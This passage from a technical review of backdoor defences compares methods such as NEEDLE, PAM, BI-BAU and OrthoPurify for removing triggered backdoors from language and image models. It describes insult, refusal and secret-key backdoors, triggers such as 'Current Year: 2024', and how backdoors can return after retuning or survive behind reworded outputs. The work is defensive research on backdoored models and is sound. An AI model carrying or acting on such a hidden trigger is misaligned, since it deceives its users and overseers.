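| Refusals, word | 0.0% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusals, year | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Secret key, word | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% | 85.5% |
| Secret key, year | 0.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

The secret-key attacks account for almost all of OSFT's average, and OSFT probably failed on them because of its training examples. These backdoors work only when a triggered prompt also asks for code, and the attackers had already trained the models to answer other triggered requests normally. OSFT's examples were general instructions, so most of them would have taught the models little new. NEEDLE measured its direction on coding prompts, and OSFT might also have removed these backdoors if it had used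 such prompts.

NEEDLE's clearer advantage over OSFT is that it changes the model's other behavior less. On the refusal backdoors, OSFT raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. OSFT trains the model to stop refusing when it sees the trigger, which evidently made it refuse less in general.

### Preserving a damaged model

All of these changes are relative to the backdoored model, which may itself be unsafe. Before any repair, the four models with insult backdoors gave harmful answers to 37% to 64% of harmful requests. On Gemma, the rates after NEEDLE were 53% for the word trigger and 67% for the year trigger, while clean fine-tuning lowered them to 39% and 42%. An edit that preserves refusal behavior doesn't fix a model that already refuses too rarely, so a defender may still need safety training afterwards.

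The fine-tuning defences improved capability for a similar reason. The attacks had lowered some benchmark scores, and further training recovered them. *TARE* measured this effect in image classifiers that had no working backdoor. Three fine-tuning defences raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points after one training schedule but lowered it by 0.78 points after another. A gain after a defence can therefore come from completing unfinished training rather than from repairing the model harmlessly.

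### Why refusal backdoors are hardest

NEEDLE did worst on the backdoors that cause refusals, where the backdoor's direction b overlaps most with the subspace NEEDLE protects. If the overlap is c, the protected edit changes each weight column 1/√(1 − c²) times as much as plain deletion does.

| Overlap c | Size of the edit relative to plain deletion |
|---|---|
| 0.19 (secret key, Gemma) | 1.02 |
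| 0.40 (insults, Gemma) | 1.09 |
| 0.60 (the worked example) | 1.25 |
| 0.86 (refusals, Qwen) | 1.96 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 |

As c approaches 1, less of b lies outside the refusal subspace, so the edit along the remaining part has to be larger. At c = 1 nothing remains, and the edit is impossible. A larger edit also magnifies any error in the measured direction. Yet the KL divergence on clean prompts was only 0.01 to 0.02 for the refusal backdoors, lower than for the insults, so the larger edits did little visible damage to ordinary answers.

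The formula creates another difficulty because it protects the refusal part of everything the matrix writes, including what the trigger causes it to write. Suppose the trigger makes a matrix write b itself, (0.6, 0.8). Plain deletion would reduce this to (0, 0), but the protected edit gives (0.6, −0.45), which still pushes towards refusal. This remainder may not matter much with an insult backdoor, but with a refusal backdoor it is part of the attack. Kim and colleagues counter it during the correction step, which is also meant to return the refusal values on triggered prompts to what they would be without the trigger.

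The researchers also had to measure b differently for these backdoors, since comparing refusals with ordinary answers would mostly measure refusal. They had the model read the same ordinary answer after a triggered and an untriggered prompt. This isolates the trigger's effect better, but the signal was 100 to 10,000 times weaker than for insults on Gemma.

Refusing a harmless request is at least partly distinct from refusing a harmful one, so an edit may be able to weaken the first while preserving some of the second. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the directions for the two kinds of refusal and found an average cosine of 0.39. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) had already used such a separation to reduce needless refusals, with an adjustable setting for how strongly to protect the useful ones. A similar setting in NEEDLE could remove more of a refusal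 backdoor but make the model somewhat less safe.

### Which parts of the method matter

Kim and colleagues tested variants of NEEDLE on the Gemma model with the insult backdoor and the word trigger.

| Variant | ASR | Loss of capability | Rise in harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.0% | 0.2% | 5.8 |
| Plain deletion | 5.5% | 0.3% | 14.0 |
| Protect one refusal direction | 2.0% | 0.7% | 11.6 |
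| Protect all four, no correction | 2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Edit layers 1 to 22 | 0.0% | 3.5% | 2.5 |
| Edit all layers | 0.0% | 4.1% | 2.1 |

Protecting four directions instead of one provides most of the safety benefit. The correction reduces harmful answers by less than one further percentage point, or about seven answers out of 749, so its value here is uncertain. Editing the early layers removed the backdoor completely and preserved safety better, but it reduced capability more and raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to about 0.2. A defender who cares more about safety than benchmark scores might prefer to edit the early layers.

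The method also worked on a larger model and on models whose attackers had trained every weight. It lowered the ASR from 100% to 0.5% on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model without increasing harmful answers. On fully fine-tuned versions of the two smaller models, it lowered the ASR from 100% to 5.0% for Gemma and 2.0% for Qwen, and harmful answers rose by at most 2.5 points. These tests covered only the insult backdoor with the word trigger, the easiest of the three behaviours apart from the secret key.

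### One direction, many weights

NEEDLE succeeds by removing a single direction in each layer, while Li and Kim found that a backdoor in Llama-2 keeps working until at least 12 consecutive MLPs lose the attack's changes. Both results can hold because many matrices can write to the same direction, and the residual stream adds up their outputs. Suppose each of 32 MLPs adds 0.05 along b when the trigger is present, and the unwanted behaviour appears once the total exceeds 1. Clearing 11 of them leaves 1.05, so the backdoor still works, while clearing 12 leaves 1.00 and stops it. NEEDLE edits both output matrices in each of 23 layers, so it removes a little from 46 matrices at once.

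The attention heads that Lin and colleagues found to be important also fit this picture. Such a head could carry information about the trigger to many MLPs, which then write the unwanted behaviour into the residual stream. This explanation is plausible, but it combines separate experiments, and nobody has traced the whole route in one model.

A complicated change in weights during fine-tuning can also have a simple effect on activations. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what LoRA adds to the output of one layer in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. For several tasks, the added vectors were almost parallel at every token they checked, even on unrelated text. They also trained a single vector that, when added to every prompt, made the model choose risky options only if a trigger was present. They suggest that the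 vector changes what the attention heads attend to, so that the heads pick up information from the trigger when it is there.

Deleting the direction has also worked in image models. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) measured a trigger direction in each of 33 backdoored image classifiers and deleted it from the matrices that write to the residual stream. The mean ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. They don't present this as a defence, since it requires the trigger. The deletion clearly failed on only one trigger, a faint picture blended over the whole of each CIFAR-100 image. The network has to recognise different parts of that trigger in different places, so a single direction may not describe it well.

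A few directions in the weight changes may also be enough to locate a backdoor in some models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compared the changes from poisoned and benign fine-tuning in models that process images and text. Most of the main directions in the two sets of changes were within 30 degrees of each other, but a few were nearly at right angles, and these encoded the backdoor. The poisoned changes were no larger overall than the benign ones and had no extra directions. GRASP searches for the largest pattern, so it could miss a backdoor like this that a comparison with benign fine-tuning could find.

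## Testing whether a removed backdoor is really gone

A repair can lower the attack success rate (ASR) to almost zero and still leave enough of the backdoor in the weights for a little further training to restore it. It can also replace the attacker's chosen output with a different bad answer, which the ASR doesn't count. Researchers have found the first problem mainly in image classifiers and the second in language models, in both cases after the models had passed the usual tests.

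### The retuning test

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly retrained repaired image classifiers on data containing a few poisoned examples. One of the defences they tested was Feature Shift Tuning (FST), which the two lead researchers had developed themselves. For CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 training images, of which one to ten carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They trained each repaired network on these images for five passes and measured the ASR again.

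The number of poisoned images has to be small, because with enough of them even a network that never had a backdoor can learn one. Ten images with the patch trigger would have raised a clean network's attack success rate considerably, so the researchers used five. They used only one image for a trigger blended over the whole picture. If a repaired network learns the backdoor from these few images and a clean control network does not, part of the old backdoor must have survived the repair.

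The table shows the researchers' figures averaged over four attacks on a ResNet-18 network at a poisoning rate of 5%. ANP prunes neurons that react strongly to small changes to the weights. I-BAU trains the network to resist artificial triggers, and BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. In the "true trigger" repair, the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes on correctly labeled images that contain it.

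| Network | Clean accuracy | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| True trigger | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FST | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| FT-SAM | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| I-BAU | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |

Of the five practical defences, FST had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) before retuning and the second-highest after it. ASR before retuning, the usual measure, was therefore a poor guide to how much of the backdoor remained. Across the main combinations of dataset, network and poisoning rate, retuning brought the average ASR back to about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST.

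Retuning did not restore every backdoor, and a single retuning result, like a single ASR, may not hold for other setups. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a blended backdoor that ANP had removed had an ASR of only 0.8% after retuning. After I-BAU, retuning returned the patch backdoor's ASR to 100% on ResNet-18 but only to 17.9% on the larger ResNet-50.

The test matters because people often fine-tune a repaired model again, perhaps on data an attacker has tampered with. Min and colleagues also found that an attacker can reactivate some of these backdoors without retraining, by altering the input images.

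*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* applies a similar test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images. The paper's repair method, OrthoPurify, needs the weights from before the suspect fine-tuning. It trains those weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples, compares the resulting change with the suspect one, and deletes the main directions of the suspect change that have no close match in the clean one. This brought the ASR to 0% in all 24 main tests. The researchers then retrained repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After two pruning defences, 50 examples were enough to restore a high ASR, but after OrthoPurify the ASR rose much more slowly. The comparison did not include a model that had never had a backdoor, so it can't show how much of any rise came from the old backdoor returning and how much from the model learning a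 new one.

### A short way back

To explain why the true trigger gave a lasting repair, Min and colleagues examined the straight line in weight space between each repaired network and the backdoored one it came from, much as Wei and colleagues did for plain fine-tuning. They mixed the two networks' weights in varying proportions and measured the ASR of each mixture. The method comes from research on linear mode connectivity, the property that loss stays low along a straight line between two trained networks.

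With the ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture, whereas with the true-trigger repair it stayed low until that share passed 80%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed at any mixture. A network can therefore move back towards the backdoor without getting worse at its normal task, and it doesn't have to move as far after an ordinary repair as after the true-trigger repair.

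The repaired networks in this test had left the backdoor region, unlike many of Wei and colleagues' fine-tuned networks, but most had stopped just outside it. The lines alone don't prove that the backdoors returned because the networks stopped so close, since retuning need not follow a straight path. A stronger test is to move a repaired network further from the backdoored one along the line and see whether the repair then lasts.

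### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) to do this without the true trigger. It starts from the backdoored weights W₀ and uses clean images together with images that contain a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the difference W₀ − W between the backdoored weights and the current ones.
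2. Take a temporary step of length ρ from W towards W₀.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at this temporary position.
4. Return to W and apply that gradient there.

PAM trains the network to classify triggered images correctly even after its weights have moved part of the way back toward their backdoored values. Suppose a single weight w is 0 in the backdoored network, and the loss on triggered images is ½(1 − w)² while w is below 1 and zero once w reaches 1. Ordinary training stops at w = 1. With ρ = 0.5, PAM measures the slope at w − 0.5, so it stops only when w reaches 1.5. If retuning later pulls the weight back by 0.4, the ordinarily trained weight ends at 0.6 and the backdoor partly returns. The weight trained with PAM ends at 1.1, where the loss is still zero and the backdoor has not returned.

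On the four attacks in the table above, PAM left an ASR of 2.2%, which rose only to 4.6% after retuning. This result supports the explanation based on distance along the line, as does a comparison with sharpness-aware minimisation, which also computes gradients at a temporary position but moves there in the direction that raises the loss fastest. When the researchers combined sharpness-aware minimisation with the same reconstructed triggers, the mean ASR after retuning was 96.5%, so a temporary step towards the backdoored weights evidently protects the network better than one in the steepest direction.

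The length of the temporary step sets the trade-off between accuracy and lasting removal. These figures are for the blended attack.

| ρ | Clean accuracy | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The researchers suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set threshold, such as 92%. But in their main CIFAR-10 tests they set ρ according to the attack, using 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do.

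PAM also lowered accuracy more on harder tasks. The drop was 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet, where the ASR after retuning was 7.5%.

### Making a network forget its backdoor

When a neural network learns a new task, it can abruptly lose its ability on an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting and usually try to prevent. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use it to remove backdoors. They treat the clean task, the backdoor and the repair as three tasks that the network learns in sequence. They define a repair as complete if the network gives the same outputs as a never-poisoned one on both clean and triggered images.

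Earlier work found that forgetting is worst when the new task resembles the old one. Zhu and colleagues derive a corresponding condition for repairs. The repair's gradients should push the weights in the opposite direction to the change that created the backdoor, and at right angles to the changes that taught the clean task. The derivation treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights, which is only an approximation for real networks. It fits the spam filter, where clean messages produced no gradient along the trigger weight and so could not make the filter forget the trigger.

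The ideal training image for such a repair is one that the backdoored network assigns to the attacker's class but a clean network would classify correctly. Images with the real trigger qualify, but the defender has neither the trigger nor a clean network. The researchers' method, BI-BAU (blind inversion–backdoor adversarial unlearning), therefore uses the partly repaired network in place of the clean one and alternates between two steps.

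The program first searches for small changes to clean images that make the original backdoored network predict the attacker's class while the current network still predicts the true class. It also favours changes that shift the image's features along the difference between the two networks' final-layer weights, because that difference approximates the backdoor's direction.

In the second step, the program trains the current network on the altered images with their correct labels. Two extra loss terms depend on the distance from the backdoored weights. One penalises changes to weights that matter for clean images, and the other rewards changes to weights that matter for the altered images. Unlike L²-SP, BI-BAU can therefore keep some weights near their backdoored values while pushing others away from them.

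If the defender doesn't know the attacker's target class, they can use the first step to search for alterations that cause any wrong answer. This version did slightly better overall. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten attacks.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – |
| True trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
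| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that BI-BAU comes close to the idealised repair with the true trigger, with an average ASR after retuning of 12.5% against 10.0%. But most of the idealised repair's average comes from one attack, Refool, which disguises its trigger as a reflection. Refool's ASR after retuning was 70.8% with the idealised repair and 11.6% with BI-BAU. BI-BAU also did better on one other attack, but on the remaining eight its ASR averaged 13.3%, compared with 0.4% for the idealised repair. So BI-BAU leaves more of the backdoor behind in most cases, and even training with the true trigger does not guarantee a lasting repair.

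PAM did far worse here than in its original tests. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its reconstructed triggers, which are less accurate when the backdoor shares features with the clean task. That can't easily explain the result for the simple patch attack, whose ASR after PAM rose from 0.0% to 58.1% with retuning. Min and colleagues had measured 3.9% for the same kind of attack, so the settings of the attack, defence or retuning probably differed.

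The terms that target the backdoor account for most of BI-BAU's resistance to retuning. In a test on four attacks, training on altered images without the extra terms left an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.3%, but retuning raised it to 65.7%. With the terms that target the backdoor, the ASR after retuning was 6.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.8%. Adding the terms that protect the clean task brought accuracy back to 84.2% and left the ASR after retuning at 5.5%.

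Repair reduces clean accuracy more when an attacker deliberately makes the backdoor resemble the clean task. Zhu and colleagues built two such attacks by training the network to give triggered images nearly the same features as genuine images of the target class. After repair and retuning, the mean ASR was only 7.7%, but clean accuracy had fallen from 92.4% to 74.8%. On a vision transformer, which uses the same basic architecture as language models, the mean ASR after retuning was 19.3%, and the patch backdoor's ASR rose back to 55.0%. Zhu and colleagues have not tested BI-BAU on language models.

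### Looking for remnants inside the network

Retuning takes extra training and requires the trigger, so a direct measure of how much of the backdoor remains in the network would be useful. Zhu and colleagues tried one on seven attacks. It compares the backdoor-related activations of the repaired network with those of the backdoored one, layer by layer, and gives a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more of the backdoor remains.

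| Repair | Mean internal score | Mean ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| BI-BAU | 0.11 | 9.6% |
| SAU | 0.12 | 80.4% |
| ANP | 0.48 | 44.1% |

The researchers present BI-BAU's low score as further evidence that it removes backdoors thoroughly, but a low score on this measure evidently doesn't rule out a quick return. SAU scored almost as low, and its backdoors came back more strongly than ANP's did. This may be because activations show what the network currently does with a triggered image, while retuning depends on how easily the weights can change.

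### When only the attacker's sentence disappears

The attack success rate (ASR) is easy to measure for an image classifier, which has a fixed list of classes that includes the attacker's target. It is harder to measure for a language model, which can express the same unwanted behaviour in many different words. If the ASR counts only one exact sentence, the backdoor will seem to be gone even when the model has only reworded that sentence slightly.

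In work published in 2026, a researcher tested how much this matters by repeating two experiments from *Backdoor Attribution*, a paper on locating and controlling backdoors in language models. The researcher fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a harmless request contained the trigger "Current Year: 2024". Both experiments rank attention heads by how much they contribute to this response. One then sets the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero. The other sums these heads' average outputs on prompts containing the trigger and subtracts the resulting vector from the activations at one layer.

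Zeroing 32 attention heads in the Llama-2 model lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.6% to 65.2% on 256 new triggered prompts. But 58 of the 256 answers were refusals in different wording, such as one beginning "We are sorry", which the ASR had counted as successes for the defence. When the researcher counted every refusal, the rate was about 99%, so zeroing the heads had almost no effect on the backdoor.

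The researcher had Gemini 3 Flash label each answer as good, strange, wrong or a refusal to judge whether the answers had become useful again. Human labels for 280 of the answers differed from Gemini's in 24 cases. After reviewing these, the researcher decided that Gemini was wrong in 13 and the human label in 11, which suggests that the two were about equally reliable.

The behavioural attack success rate then measures how much of the model's normal usefulness the trigger still takes away:

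behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal / share expected without the trigger).

After the vector subtraction, Llama-2 gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected share of 65.63%. The ratio is 0.464, so the behavioural ASR is 53.6%, down from 100% before the subtraction. Dividing by the expected share matters because Llama-2 gave good answers only about two thirds of the time even without a trigger. For Qwen, the shares were 20.70% and 73.83%, and the behavioural ASR fell from 99.5% to 72.0%.

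| Model | Reduction in ordinary ASR | Reduction in behavioural ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 28% |

The choice of measure also changed which intervention looked best. On Llama-2, the ordinary ASR was lowest when the researcher subtracted the vector at layer 20, but 69.5% of the answers there were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which is the attacker's sentence without its first two words. Layer 11, the source of the 46% in the table, gave about ten times as many good answers. That ratio would put good answers at layer 20 at about 3%, and its behavioural reduction at only about 5 points. A defender who relied on the ordinary ASR would therefore have chosen layer 20, where the repair had largely failed.

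These results come from one backdoor in two models, and its output was a refusal, which is easy to reword. A backdoor that writes a web address or inserts a particular line of code has an output that can vary less. The experiments also changed attention heads and activations in a finished model, so they don't show how much the ordinary ASR overstates the success of fine-tuning defences. The concern still applies to any defence that researchers test by searching for one phrase. The OrthoPurify experiments, for example, counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained "you have been hacked lol". The paper's examples show normal captions after the repair, but its main scores for caption quality cover only images without the trigger.

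### Damage that looks like removal

The behavioural measure is also ambiguous, because it counts any loss of quality as an effect of the trigger. Suppose a model normally gives good answers to 60% of prompts, and a repair removes the backdoor completely but damages the model, which now gives good answers to only 30%, with or without the trigger. The behavioural ASR would be 50%, even though the trigger has no effect. A defender can tell damage from a surviving backdoor by also testing the repaired model on prompts without the trigger.

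The researcher did this for the attention heads. As he or she set more heads to zero, both models gave worse answers to ordinary prompts and began to refuse some harmless ones. In Qwen, this damage was visible with two heads removed, before the backdoor had weakened much. No number of removed heads improved the triggered answers in either model without harming the ordinary ones.

The ordinary ASR can mislead in the opposite way, because damage to the model can make a defence look successful. A model that can no longer write coherent sentences won't produce the attacker's sentence either. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested Antidote, which prunes weights after fine-tuning, against a backdoor in the embedding layer. The paper suggests that the lower ASR on a Qwen model may reflect a general decline in the model's output rather than precise removal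 of the backdoor.

*TARE* proposes a control for this kind of damage in image classifiers. The researchers also apply each defence to a "twin", a network trained the same way but with so few poisoned images (at most ten) that no working backdoor forms. Any accuracy the twin loses therefore cannot result from removing a backdoor. Seven of the eight defences tested against the patch attack lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. The eighth, an unlearning method called ABL, destroyed 41 of 50 twins in a wider set of tests.
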